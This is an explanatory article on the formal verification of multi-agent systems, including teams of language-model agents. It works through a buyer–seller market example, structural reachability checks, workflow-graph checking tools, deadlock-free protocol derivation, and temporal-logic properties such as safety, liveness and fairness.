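# Formal verification of multi-agent systems: checking agent specifications before building a prototype

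## Agents, specifications, models and prototypes

Formal verification of multi-agent systems uses mathematics, mostly through automatic tools, to establish whether a group of interacting programs or robots can ever violate a stated requirement. It is a branch of software engineering with roots in logic and artificial intelligence, and engineers apply it to trading programs, robot swarms and teams of language models. They can check finished code, or they can check a written description of the design much earlier, before anyone has built on it, when correcting a mistake means editing a page or two.

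An agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions based on what it observes. A multi-agent system is several agents acting in a shared environment. In *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, a survey from around 2000, Wooldridge and Ciancarini also require an agent to keep a private state, pursue goals on its own initiative and deal with other agents. They contrast agents with the "objects" of ordinary programming, whose public procedures run whenever another part of the program calls them. An agent may refuse another agent's request, so a designer has to allow for refusal.

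### The vocabulary, in a small market

*Rapid Prototyping of Large Multi-Agent Systems through Logic Programming* (Vasconcelos, Robertson and colleagues, 2003) uses a market as its running example, which we also use here. A buyer announces what it wants, sellers reply with prices, and the buyer accepts or rejects them.

Before building the system, designers write a specification, which is a precise description of how these agents may behave. For the market, it lists the messages a buyer or seller may send at each stage. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes a specification as the set of all legal executions of a system, which is probably the most useful way to picture it. The market's specification doesn't determine what any particular buyer will do, but it rules out, for example, an offer made without a request.

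A model is the mathematical object that a tool analyses, usually a set of states and the steps between them. A state describes everything that matters at one moment, such as which requests are open, which offers have arrived and what each seller has in stock. A step, such as a seller sending an offer, leads from one state to the next. Many tools derive the model directly from the specification, so people often use the two words loosely.

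A property is a statement that the system must satisfy, for example "no seller sells the same item twice". Suppose a seller has one lamp, and buyers A and B both ask for it. The seller offers the lamp to A and, before A replies, offers it to B as well. Both buyers accept, so the seller has sold the same lamp twice. The two requests, two offers and two acceptances form a counterexample, a sequence of steps in the model that violates the property. The fault would not have occurred if A had asked, received the offer and accepted before B asked. Each possible order in which the steps of several agents occur is an interleaving, and this fault occurs only in some interleavings.

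### Why these systems are hard to test

Testing a multi-agent system is difficult mainly because its behavior depends on the order in which the agents act. Two agents that take three steps each can interleave in 20 ways. Three such agents have 1,680 possible orders, and four have 369,600. A tester who simply runs the system sees the common orders repeatedly and may never see one that causes a failure.

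Newcombe and colleagues describe a case from DynamoDB, a data store that Amazon launched in 2012. The engineer who designed its replication mechanism had tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. The engineer had also run long stress tests on real hardware and written informal proofs of correctness, which exposed several early bugs. The engineer then spent a couple of weeks writing a specification in TLA+, a language based on set theory and logic. An automatic check of that specification found that data could be lost if a particular series of failures and recoveries interleaved with other processing. The shortest sequence that showed the bug was 35 steps long. The error was in the design, which the code had followed faithfully. This is one firm's account of its own projects, but the bug itself is hard to dispute.

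Ordering faults also tend to last a long time. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 bugs that appear only under particular interleavings. These had stayed in the kernel for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for kernel bugs in general. Kernel threads are not agents in any interesting sense, so these figures apply only loosely to multi-agent systems. Still, two threads or fewer were enough to trigger 98.5% of the bugs, which should encourage anyone who builds small models. However, 27.5% of them also needed a specific hardware interrupt, so a model that left out the environment would have missed those.

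Agents would be hard to test even if they ran one at a time, because they choose what to do. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) set parallelism aside and studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a common design in which an agent picks from a library of plans according to what it currently believes. One of their small examples has a single goal and two plans for reaching it, one with three actions and the other with two. If no action can fail, there are two paths through the program. If actions can fail and the agent gives up after a failure, there are seven. BDI agents try the other plan instead, which raises the number to 19. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected agents to be hard to test, but they were surprised by how much failure handling increased the number of paths.

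### Verification, validation and two ways of checking

Verification establishes whether the model satisfies the stated property, while validation establishes whether the property and the overall design are what people wanted. A designer might verify that no buyer ever pays more than its limit, then learn that the users had meant the limit to include delivery. No tool can find that error, because the mathematics is correct. Wooldridge and Ciancarini, however, use "verification" only for showing that a finished system matches its specification, a relation this report calls conformance.

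Verification also covers only the properties that somebody thought to check. Engineers at Amazon specified part of an internal lock manager and gained confidence in it, but they missed a bug that could stop the system from making progress, because they had not checked any property about progress.

Model checking automatically tests a property against every behaviour of a model. Given a model *M* and a property *φ* in a formal language, the tool decides whether *M* ⊨ *φ*, meaning that *φ* holds in *M*. If it does not, the tool can usually print a counterexample. For one widely used logic, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the property multiplied by the number of states. However, the number of states can be very large. Ten sellers that can each be in one of four conditions already give about a million combinations. The model must normally also be finite. In *Verifying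 Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues require the user to set a maximum for the number of beliefs an agent holds, the messages waiting for it and several other quantities, and the answer holds within those bounds.

In deductive proof, an engineer expresses the program or design as a set of logical axioms and shows that the property follows from them as a theorem. A proof can cover any number of agents, or data of any size, without checking states one by one. It takes far more labour than model checking, and adding time and belief to the logic makes the proofs harder still. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that teams at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, routinely model-check their designs and judge proof worth the effort for critical security boundaries, such as the rules that determine who may access what.

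### From requirement to code, and back

The work has a natural order, though few projects go through it only once.

1. People state in ordinary language what they want from the system.
2. Designers write the specification. It has to cover the surroundings too: lost messages, crashed agents, mistakes by human operators.
3. They state the properties. Newcombe and colleagues do this before describing the design, so that they begin from what must go right instead of trying to imagine everything that might go wrong.
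4. They run the check. A counterexample sends them back, but not always to the same place. In the lamp example the seller's rules may be at fault, or the property may be too strict because the seller can order another lamp. Perhaps nobody ever decided whether one lamp may be on offer to two buyers, and then the designers have to go back to the people who wanted the market.
5. They build a prototype, an early running version that exists to teach them about the design. What they learn may change the specification, and then they run the check again.
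6. They write the production code and test whether it still matches the specification. Later changes to the product start the cycle again.

A prototype is still useful after a design has passed its checks. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that the overall behaviour of many agents is often impossible to predict, and that designers learn it only by experiment. In their market, a cautious buyer who waits for several offers may choose better than an impetuous buyer, or may lose the goods to one. How often each happens depends on who else is trading. A designer could hardly state these frequencies as a property in advance, but can run the market and count the outcomes.

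A prototype can be throwaway or evolutionary. Engineers build a throwaway prototype quickly to answer a question, then discard it and keep the answer and the specification. They change an evolutionary prototype step by step until it becomes the product. The choice affects the checking because shortcuts in throwaway code do little harm as long as they do not distort the answer. In an evolutionary prototype, any shortcut may reach customers, and each change can carry the code further from the specification that passed the check. The method of Vasconcelos and colleagues is closer to evolutionary prototyping. Their software generates simple agents from the specification, and engineers then extend those agents, ideally without losing the behaviour that the specification requires.

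### How agent engineering took up formal methods

In the 1990s, researchers had elaborate logics for describing agents well before they had good ways to use them. The best known described agents' beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A designer could write that if one agent believes a valve is open, it should intend that a second agent believe so too. Wooldridge and Ciancarini criticize such formulas as "ungrounded" because nobody could work out what an actual program's beliefs and intentions were. An efficient algorithm for model-checking BDI logic existed by then, but it needed a model as input, and it was unclear how to obtain one from a program. One way to avoid this problem was to use Concurrent METATEM, a language in which an agent directly executes its temporal-logic specification, so there is no separate program to check against it.

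In the mid-2000s, Bordini and colleagues automatically translated programs written in AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, into the input of two existing model checkers. A belief in AgentSpeak is an entry in a data structure, so a tool can test a claim about an agent's beliefs as a claim about stored data. This method requires an existing agent program, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues check the rules of interaction before any agent exists.

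As late as 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield judged formal methods for agent systems not yet ready for real-world use. In the same year, Newcombe and colleagues reported that Amazon had applied TLA+ to ten large systems, but these were cloud services, whose components do not pursue goals of their own. The industrial tools thus matured in a field adjacent to agent research. Many Amazon engineers struggled with TLA+, and Brooker and Desai describe a later move towards P, a language in which a design is a set of state machines that exchange messages.

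Teams of language-model agents have brought the two lines of work together. They are distributed systems, with all the usual ordering faults, and their components are slow and unpredictable. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives a hypothetical example. A flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds composing its request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent then books the 14th, although no component has malfunctioned. Wooldridge and Ciancarini had warned against assuming that the world does not change while a procedure runs, and a language model lengthens the gap between reading and acting to seconds or minutes. Khan also reproduced a related fault, a silently lost update, in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

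Designers can formally check a team of language-model agents even though nobody can write down in advance what a language model will produce. They model the team by letting each agent make any choice the specification permits, then test all of those choices. Xia (2026), in *TraceFix*, uses this approach to check a team's coordination rules before any agent runs. According to *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), designers can guarantee in advance that the pattern of messages is sound and free of deadlock (when unfinished agents wait for one another and none can act), but not that a language model's answers are right or that the task will succeed.

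Much of this work is very new. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), nobody had yet connected the classical verification of multi-agent systems to the rules by which language-model agents negotiate. It proposes a lighter method that checks individual messages while the system runs. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues found 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying or enforcing the safety of language-model agents' plans. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

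## Writing a specification and checking its structure

A designer can specify the market of buyers and sellers in at least three ways. A global protocol describes the whole conversation as an observer would see it: a request, then offers, then an acceptance or a rejection. The designer can also write one process per agent, giving the buyer and the seller separate lists of steps. The system is then whatever can happen when the processes run side by side. Builders of language-model teams often draw a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps of the job and whose edges show which steps may follow which.

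Each form leaves something out. A global protocol doesn't specify how an agent learns what stage the conversation has reached. When a buyer accepts an offer, the protocol moves to its next stage, but the other sellers may not know. Separate processes address this because each one lists exactly what its agent sends and waits for. But they don't describe the conversation as a whole, so a tool has to combine them to check whether a buyer might wait for a reply that no seller ever sends. A workflow graph usually omits the data that determines which branch the system takes.

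### Translating Gaia and PASSI

Agent designers had methods for planning a system before they had tools to check the plan. One method, Gaia, treats a system as an organisation of roles. Each role has permissions, which list the resources it may read or change, and responsibilities, which cover what it should bring about and what it must keep true throughout. Akhtar (2015), in *Requirements, Formal Verification and Model transformations of an Agent-based System*, translated a Gaia design by hand into Finite State Processes (FSP), a notation that gives each agent its own process. The design describes robots that carry material between two storehouses along a single-lane road of nine sections. Loaded and empty robots can meet head-on in sections 3 to 5, and the empty one must then back away and park until the other has passed.

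Most of Gaia's notation has a direct counterpart in FSP. Sequences and choices carry over unchanged, and repetition becomes a process that returns to its own beginning. The road also becomes a process, with 14 states. Gaia separates activities, which an agent performs alone, from protocols, which involve another agent, but FSP has only actions. Akhtar therefore turned each protocol into a shared action, which both processes perform at the same instant. This leaves out the time a message takes to arrive, so the model cannot contain a fault caused by a late message.

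Translating by hand can also introduce errors, and Akhtar's process for a loaded carrier seems to contain one. A carrier that detects another on the shared stretch waits and then stops permanently, although loaded carriers are supposed to have priority. Under the Gaia role, it should apparently continue to the unloading point. A carrier that has delivered its load ends in the same stop state, so a check that every carrier can reach a permitted ending would pass even though this load was never delivered.

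*Formal Development of Multi-Agent Systems with FPASSI* (Mazouz, Mokhati and Badri, 2017) automates the translation for another method, PASSI, which takes designers from requirements to code through a series of diagrams. The tool reads five kinds of PASSI diagram and generates a specification in Maude, a language whose programs consist of rewriting rules. A rule has the form *t* → *t′* if *C*, meaning that when condition *C* holds, the part *t* of the system's state may turn into *t′*. In the paper's example, three agents run a cash machine. If the customer enters a wrong PIN, one rule moves the security agent from authenticating the customer to sending the result, and adds a notification to the state that asks for a correct PIN. Maude can execute such rules, so before writing any code for the machine, the designers could simulate a €500 withdrawal and see what each agent had done.

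A generator avoids copying errors, but it reproduces any mistake in the diagrams. The designer must still write the properties by hand, in a logic for statements about order and time, and Mazouz and colleagues expect the designer to know both that logic and Maude. They wrote five properties for the cash machine, two of which described unwanted behaviour, such as the security agent reporting the result of a card check it had not made.

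### The agora scene

Some faults are visible without any logic because they depend only on how the states are connected. Vasconcelos and colleagues divide their market into four scenes: admission, the agora where trading happens, settlement of debts, and departure. A scene is a tuple (*R*, *W*, *w*0, *Wf*, *WA*, *WE*, *Θ*, *λ*). *R* is the set of roles and *W* is the set of states, with one initial state *w*0 and a set of final states *Wf*. For each role, *WA* gives the states at which an agent may enter, and *WE* gives those at which it may leave. *Θ* is the set of edges between states, and *λ* labels each edge with a message.

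The agora has two roles, buyer and seller, and four states, w0 to w3. Only w3 is final. Eight edges connect the states:

| From | To | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | w1 | The buyer asks all sellers for an item |
| w1 | w2 | A seller makes an offer |
| w1 | w2 | Nothing (no message) |
| w2 | w2 | A seller makes an offer |
| w2 | w3 | The buyer accepts an offer |
| w2 | w3 | The buyer rejects an offer |
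| w2 | w3 | Nothing (no message) |
| w3 | w3 | The buyer rejects an offer |

In w0 the buyer has not yet made a request. In w1 it has sent one, in w2 it collects offers, and in w3 it has decided and can reject the remaining offers. The two edges without a message let the scene finish when no seller responds. Buyers enter at w0 and leave at w3. Sellers can do the same, but they may also enter late, at w2, or leave early, at w1. Those that leave early presumably don't stock the item.

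### Running the check by hand

A state passes the check if the scene can reach it and can still finish from it. The check computes the set of states the scene can reach and the set of states from which it can finish, then compares both sets with *W*.

To find the states reachable from the start, begin with the initial state and keep adding any state that an edge leads to:

{w0} → {w0, w1} → {w0, w1, w2} → {w0, w1, w2, w3}

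To find the states from which the end is reachable, begin with the final state and work backwards, adding any state that has an edge into the set:

{w3} → {w2, w3} → {w1, w2, w3} → {w0, w1, w2, w3}

Both sets contain all four states, so the agora passes. Vasconcelos and colleagues implement this check in four lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, plus a routine that finds paths. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states and edges, so even a large protocol takes very little time to check.

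Suppose the designer now allows haggling by adding a fifth state, w4, and an edge from w2 to w4 on which the buyer makes a counter-offer, but forgets to write the seller's reply. The forward check reaches all five states, but the backward check from w3 still finds only w0, w1, w2 and w3, because no edge leaves w4. The difference between the two sets is {w4}, a state that the scene can enter but never leave, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call a sink. The counterexample is a request, an offer and a counter-offer. Any buyer that accepts or rejects straight away still finishes normally, so tests with buyers that never haggle would miss the fault.

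Checking only for states with no outgoing edge can miss errors. If the designer lets the buyer repeat its counter-offer, w4 gains an edge to itself and the check finds nothing, although the backward set still lacks w4. If the designer instead draws an edge from w4 to w3 but forgets the one from w2 to w4, the backward set contains w4 but the forward set doesn't, so haggling can never start. The correct repair keeps the edge from w2 to w4 and adds one from w4 back to w2, on which the seller makes a new offer. Both sets then contain all five states.

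The check ignores the labels on the edges, so it misses faults even in the original agora. The graph allows a buyer to send its request, take the silent edge from w1 to w2, and then accept an offer that nobody made. The states also don't record what a seller has in stock, so a seller can sell one lamp to two buyers. To catch these faults, a designer has to state properties about order and data.

### Whether a checked scene stays checked

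Vasconcelos and colleagues write that a scene, once checked, "need not be checked again when new parts are added". This is correct for paths inside the scene. Attaching a settlement scene to the agora removes no edge between w0 and w3, so every existing path remains. The saving is worthwhile because designers can check four small graphs instead of every combination of their outcomes.

They also claim that a scene's connections to other scenes cannot affect its checked properties, which is harder to accept. The check establishes only that a path exists, and the agents in the scene may be unable to follow it. Suppose the admission rules change so that only sellers can enter the agora. The sellers then wait at w0 forever because the only edge out requires a buyer's request, even though the scene passed the check. Such restrictions are an ordinary part of the method, which lets each connection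 between scenes limit who passes through it.

The published market also has a gap. In the listing of connections, every route into the agora arrives at w0 and every route out leaves from w3. A seller has the right to leave at w1 and to enter at w2, but no route connects to either state. The agora passes when checked by itself, and so does the chain of four scenes, because each scene is reachable from admission and can lead to departure. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a separate check that every entry and exit state has a connection, and their own example would fail it at both w1 and w2. They may have simplified the listing for print, but faults like this appear when people join parts that each passed separately.

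A more cautious rule would keep the result for a scene's interior and recheck the connections whenever they change. Requirements that span several scenes require checking the whole market in any case. For example, one connection from w3 leads to settlement and another leads directly to departure. The conditions on those two connections, which neither scene contains, determine whether a buyer can accept a lamp and go home without paying.

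### Workflow graphs taken from code

Many engineers who build teams of language-model agents have already written a specification without intending to, because their frameworks store the order of steps as a graph or in a form that a program can convert to one. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically extracts this graph from four frameworks and checks it before the agents run.

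The extraction differs by framework. LangGraph lists nodes and edges explicitly. CrewAI has a list of tasks, whose order depends on whether they run in sequence or under a manager. In AutoGen, the graph follows from how agents take turns in a group chat, and Google's Agent Development Kit nests sequential, parallel and looping agents inside one another. Agentproof converts all of these into one kind of graph and labels each node as, for example, a language-model call, a tool, a human step or a router (a step that chooses between branches). This saves users from writing a model by hand, which takes about 60 lines for an eight-node email workflow in SPIN, an established model checker.

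The tool then runs six structural checks. Xavier and colleagues tried them on 18 workflows:

| Check | Workflows that failed |
|---|---|
| Every exit is reachable from the entry | 1 |
| Every reachable node can reach an exit | No separate count |
| Every node except an exit has an edge out | 2 |
| Every edge out of a router is conditional | 1 |
| The graph contains a human step | 10 |
| Every tool node names its tools | 1 |

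One of the dead ends is the same kind of fault as the haggling one. An email agent sorts incoming messages and drafts replies, but the developer never connected the drafting step for normal-priority mail to the sending step. Agentproof prints the path to the stuck node. In a brainstorming workflow, the agents take turns forever. Every agent's node has an outgoing edge, so only the reachability checks can detect this loop.

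Five of the 18 workflows had a structural defect, but this doesn't show how common such defects are, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. The result shows only that the tool finds the defects it should find. The ten missing human steps are weaker evidence still, because only three were clear violations. Six were arguable, and the researchers counted one as a false alarm. Their reported precision of 75% leaves out the arguable cases.

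The human-step check is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it requires only that a human step exist somewhere in the graph. If a developer added an approval step and connected it to the exit but forgot to connect anything to it, the step would never run. The workflow would still pass all six checks, since none of them looks for unreachable ordinary nodes. An optional, stricter version deletes every human step from the graph and searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path leads to that tool without human review. Both versions depend on recognising human steps, which the verification tool does for LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name. It treats a human step with any other name as a language-model step, and it would presumably treat a language-model step named "humanize_tone" as a human step.

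Agentproof also checks policy rules, such as "no step may delete a database table". It turns each rule into a small automaton, a machine that changes state as events occur and has one state for "violated". It then searches pairs of workflow nodes and automaton states. If it reaches a pair that contains "violated", the path to that pair is a counterexample. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, and the largest search in the study covered 24 pairs. Xavier and colleagues also generated ten random runs of each workflow. The search found the violations exposed by those runs, as well as a missing review that the runs did not expose.

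Some of the rules are weaker than their names suggest. One is meant to require human review after an agent drafts an email. Its automaton starts in "idle", moves to "waiting" when a draft appears, and returns to "idle" after a review. It moves to "violated" only if a second draft appears while it is waiting. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it and ends without any review therefore passes. The rule for approving software deployments has the same form, so approval comes after the deployment, which is probably unintended.

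The structural checks are fast enough. They took 0.04 milliseconds on a graph of 50 nodes and about 105 milliseconds on one of 5,000, while the 18 workflows had between 5 and 12 nodes each. The extraction is a bigger concern. It recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks, and real projects are messier. Agentproof also treats every branch as possible, so it misses no violation on a path in the graph, but it can report violations on paths the running system would never take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. Some frameworks also let agents change the graph during a run, and when they do, the earlier result is out of date.

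### Deriving agents that cannot deadlock

Most of these methods look for faults in a finished description, as TraceFix does with the coordination rules of language-model teams. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* instead presents a language whose design rules out deadlock. A specification in this language is a text version of a message sequence chart, which is a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. A program derives each agent's part from the whole chart.

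This approach specifies how agents learn what stage the conversation has reached, which a global protocol leaves out. In their simulation, Vasconcelos and colleagues use an administrator program that moves all the agents in a scene to the next state together, so all of them wait for the slowest. Instead of using an administrator, the newer language adds messages at the points where an agent could not otherwise know what to do.

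In a workflow written in this language, an agent either sends a message to another agent or performs an action, such as calling a language model, using a tool or asking a person. Designers combine these statements with sequences, conditionals and loops. Each conditional or loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat the loop.

The derivation goes through the workflow statement by statement. For a message from X to Y, X's program gets a "send", Y's program gets a "receive", and other agents get nothing. An action goes only to the agent that performs it. For a conditional that B owns, B makes the decision and sends the outcome to every other agent that appears in either branch:

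recipients = (agents in the "true" branch ∪ agents in the "false" branch) \ {B}

Each recipient waits for B's decision and then follows the corresponding branch of its own program. Loops work the same way, with one such message per round. In general, these extra messages are unavoidable. For example, if A repeatedly tosses a coin in private and B must take one step per toss, B cannot determine when to stop unless A sends it a message.

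In the paper's main example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human should review it. If so, the plan goes to the reviewer, whose critique goes to an orchestrator. In either case the plan also goes to an executor, which sends its result to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator combines whatever it has. The four derived programs are:

| Agent | Derived program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan and decide on review. Send the decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. If review is needed, send the plan to the reviewer; if not, record that. Send the plan to the executor. |
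| Reviewer | Wait for the decision. If review is needed, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the decision. If review is needed, receive the critique. Then receive the result and combine them. |

The reviewer and the executor can work at the same time, and the executor may well finish first. If the orchestrator handled whichever message arrived first, it would then take the result before the critique, and the run could no longer finish as the workflow prescribes. Receiving the planner's decision means the orchestrator can wait for the critique. The executor doesn't need this message because it does the same thing whatever the planner decides.

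A set of derived programs is deadlock-free if every partial run can continue to a complete one. An informal argument shows why derived programs have this property. At any point in a partial run, there is an earliest statement on the chosen path through the workflow that some agent has not completed, and every agent has finished everything before it. If the statement is an action, its agent can perform it now. If it is a message, either the sender is free to send it, or it has already been sent and the receiver is free to receive it. So some agent can always take a step. The full proof also covers agents that have run ahead into later parts of the workflow, and shows that the others can always catch up consistently. The researchers checked the full proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

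The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The sender and receiver of each message agree on how many values it contains and on their types.
- Each pair of agents has its own queue in each direction, which delivers every message in order and never fills up. If the network lost the planner's decision, the orchestrator would wait forever.
- Every loop ends. In another example, two language models reconsider a medical diagnosis until they agree, and a counter stops them after a fixed number of rounds. Without it they might never agree, and the theorem would not apply.
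- Every action returns. A human reviewer who never answers leaves the orchestrator stuck, and the paper leaves timeouts to future work.

The agents must also run the derived programs. ZipperGen, the Python implementation, ensures this by giving each agent its own thread and calling a language model only inside an action, so the model cannot add or skip protocol messages.

A workflow without deadlocks can still do the wrong thing. In a small experiment, the researchers asked six language models to write workflows that split an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. In half of the cases, the problem contained a division by zero, which by convention was meant to make the whole answer 0. Three models never produced a workflow that ZipperGen accepted, even with eight attempts per run. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, produced an acceptable one on the first attempt in all ten runs. All ten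 workflows ran to the end, but four returned −10 instead of 0 because the model had set only the result of the division to 0.

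## Stating the properties and detecting meaningless passes

Requirements such as "every offer gets an answer" concern what happens during a run and in what order, so the agora's structural check cannot test them. Designers write them as formulas in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

### Formulas about a run

A run is an infinite sequence of states *s*0, *s*1, *s*2 and so on. If a system stops, its last state simply repeats forever, a convention that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, use so that one set of definitions covers every program. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false at each position of a run. A plain statement such as "the buyer has accepted" depends only on the state at that position. Four operators look further ahead:

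| Formula | Reading | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| G *φ* | always *φ* | *φ* is true at *i* and at every later position |
| F *φ* | eventually *φ* | *φ* is true at *i* or at some later position |
| X *φ* | next *φ* | *φ* is true at *i* + 1 |
| *φ* U *ψ* | *φ* until *ψ* | *ψ* is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and *φ* is true from *i* up to the position before *j* |

A model satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0 of every run. The operators can be nested, so GF *φ* means that *φ* is true infinitely often, and FG *φ* means that from some point on *φ* stays true. The weak until, *φ* W *ψ*, requires *φ* to stay true until *ψ* becomes true, or forever if *ψ* never does.

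*CaMeLoT* (2026), which checks a language-model agent's plan before the agent carries it out, gives two policies for a team that handles security alerts. One is "Any isolation of a host requires Incident Response (IR) approval", where a host is a computer on the network. For each host *h*, this becomes:

¬isolate(*h*) W approve(*h*)

The formula settles a question that the sentence leaves open. One approval here covers every later isolation of the same host, and a team that wants a fresh approval each time needs a different formula. The other policy is that an incident ticket must exist at every step, and that the agent must resolve or escalate it before finishing:

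G ticket ∧ (¬finish U (resolved ∨ escalated))

Read strictly, this is false for an agent whose first step is to create the ticket. Somebody has to decide whether that matters.

An English sentence can also leave the order of "some" and "always" unclear. "Some server is always online" can mean that at every moment at least one server is online, or that one particular server stays online throughout. These two readings are different formulas. *Temporal Properties*, part of the online tutorial Learn TLA+, gives an example in which two servers are both online at first, then only the second, then both again, then only the first. Neither server stays online throughout, so this run satisfies only the first reading.

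### Safety and liveness

An invariant is a condition on single states that must be true in every reachable state, such as "no two buyers own the same lamp". Its formula is G *p*, where *p* contains no temporal operators. Some requirements with "never" in them are not invariants. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a clock that never runs backwards. Detecting a violation of this rule requires comparing two readings of the clock.

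Invariants and the clock rule are both safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made this distinction exact by treating a property *P* as the set of runs that satisfy it:

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
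- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in *P*.

Testers can observe the violation of a safety property, such as selling one lamp twice, because nothing that happens later can undo it. They can never observe the violation of a pure liveness property, such as "every offer eventually gets an answer", because however long they wait, the answer may still come. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. "Every offer gets an answer within five steps" is irreversibly violated once five steps have passed without an answer. Designers who have a deadline in mind should probably include it in the specification.

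Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. *CaMeLoT* presents its ticket policy as liveness, but by these definitions the policy has both parts. The safety part forbids finishing with an open ticket, and the liveness part requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate the ticket. If the designer replaced U with W, an agent could work on one ticket forever without breaking the policy.

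### Some runs, all runs and most runs

An LTL formula has to be true on every run, so it cannot state that an outcome merely remains possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it puts A ("on every path from the current state") or E ("on some path from the current state") in front of each temporal operator. EF goal means that some path reaches the goal, and AG *p* means that *p* is true in every state on every path. According to *Non-probabilistic Properties*, a page of the manual for the model checker PRISM, the tool prints a path to the goal if EF goal is true, and a path to a violation if AG *p* is false.

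The backward half of the agora's structural check amounts to AG EF end, which means that from every reachable state, some path leads to the end. This is much weaker than AF end, which means that every path gets there. The protocol for coding agents in *LoopSkill* (2026) illustrates the difference. Its state diagram had a route to completion, but agents had to supply exact field names, pick the right file identities and give reports in a prescribed form. In the evaluation, no run was complete under the protocol's rules. If a run had to meet ten such requirements and met each one 80% of the time, it would finish about 11% of the time.

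Probabilistic logics can express this kind of requirement. The formula P≥*p* [*φ*] is true in a state if a run starting there satisfies *φ* with probability at least *p*. For example, PRISM's *Property specification* includes a formula that is true when the probability of more than five errors in the first 100 time units is below 0.1. To use these logics, someone has to supply a probability for each step in the model.

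It matters where the probability goes. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) uses the requirement "99% of the executions answer each request eventually", which limits the share of runs in which any request goes unanswered:

P≥0.99 [G (request → F answer)]

A designer might instead write that each request has a 99% chance of an answer:

AG (request → P≥0.99 [F answer])

With 100 independent requests per run, a system that just meets the second formula answers all of them in only about 37% of runs.

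### The unanswered offer

Suppose the market's users want every offer to be answered eventually. Let offer(*S*) be true in the state just after seller *S* makes an offer, and let accept(*S*) and reject(*S*) be true just after the buyer accepts or rejects it. If each seller makes at most one offer, the requirement for each seller *S* is:

G (offer(*S*) → F (accept(*S*) ∨ reject(*S*)))

The agora violates this in three steps:

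| Position | State | What has just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | w0 | Nothing yet |
| 1 | w1 | The buyer asks for a lamp |
| 2 | w2 | Seller *S* offers one |
| 3 | w3 | The buyer takes the edge without a message |
| 4, 5, … | w3 | Nothing, because the scene has ended |

An offer occurs at position 2, and no acceptance or rejection follows. The graph allows the silent edge from w2 to w3 even when a request has attracted offers. The CTL formula AG (offer(*S*) → EF (accept(*S*) ∨ reject(*S*))) is true of the same graph because the buyer could always reply.

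Deleting the silent edge doesn't fix the problem. A buyer who received no offers could then leave w2 only by accepting or rejecting an offer that nobody made. And if two sellers make offers and the buyer accepts one, the scene can still end without the buyer replying to the other seller, because the rejection loop at w3 is optional.

A better repair records the sellers whose offers are open in a set *O*. Each offer adds its seller to *O*, each acceptance or rejection removes one, and the buyer can answer only sellers in *O*. The state w3 is no longer final. A silent edge leads from it to a new final state, w4, and the buyer can take that edge only when *O* is empty. The silent edge from w2 to w3 can stay, because the buyer must now reject any remaining offers before leaving. Agents now leave the scene from w4, so the designer must also move the connections to settlement and departure there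 and recheck them.

### Fairness

The repaired agora still violates the formula. A model lists the steps that agents may take, but it doesn't force them to take any unless the designer adds that requirement. In one run, the offer arrives and the buyer does nothing from then on.

Fairness assumptions exclude such runs. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible from some point on must eventually occur. Strong fairness also covers a step that repeatedly becomes possible and then impossible, as when an agent waits for a lock that others keep taking and releasing. Weak fairness for the buyer is enough here. While an offer is open, the buyer can always act, either by moving from w2 to w3 or by rejecting an offer in w3. No new offers arrive in w3, so *O* eventually becomes empty and every seller has an answer.

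The fairness assumption needs as much care as the property, because a bad assumption can hide the fault. In the original agora, the rejection loop at w3 remains possible after the buyer has silently moved there. If the designer assumed weak fairness for each of the buyer's possible replies, the checker would discard the violating run and the formula would pass. But the original rules let the buyer walk away at that point, and real buyers would do so. In the repaired version, the buyer is not allowed to leave, so the assumption excludes only buyers that crash or hang. The market may still need a timeout for those buyers.

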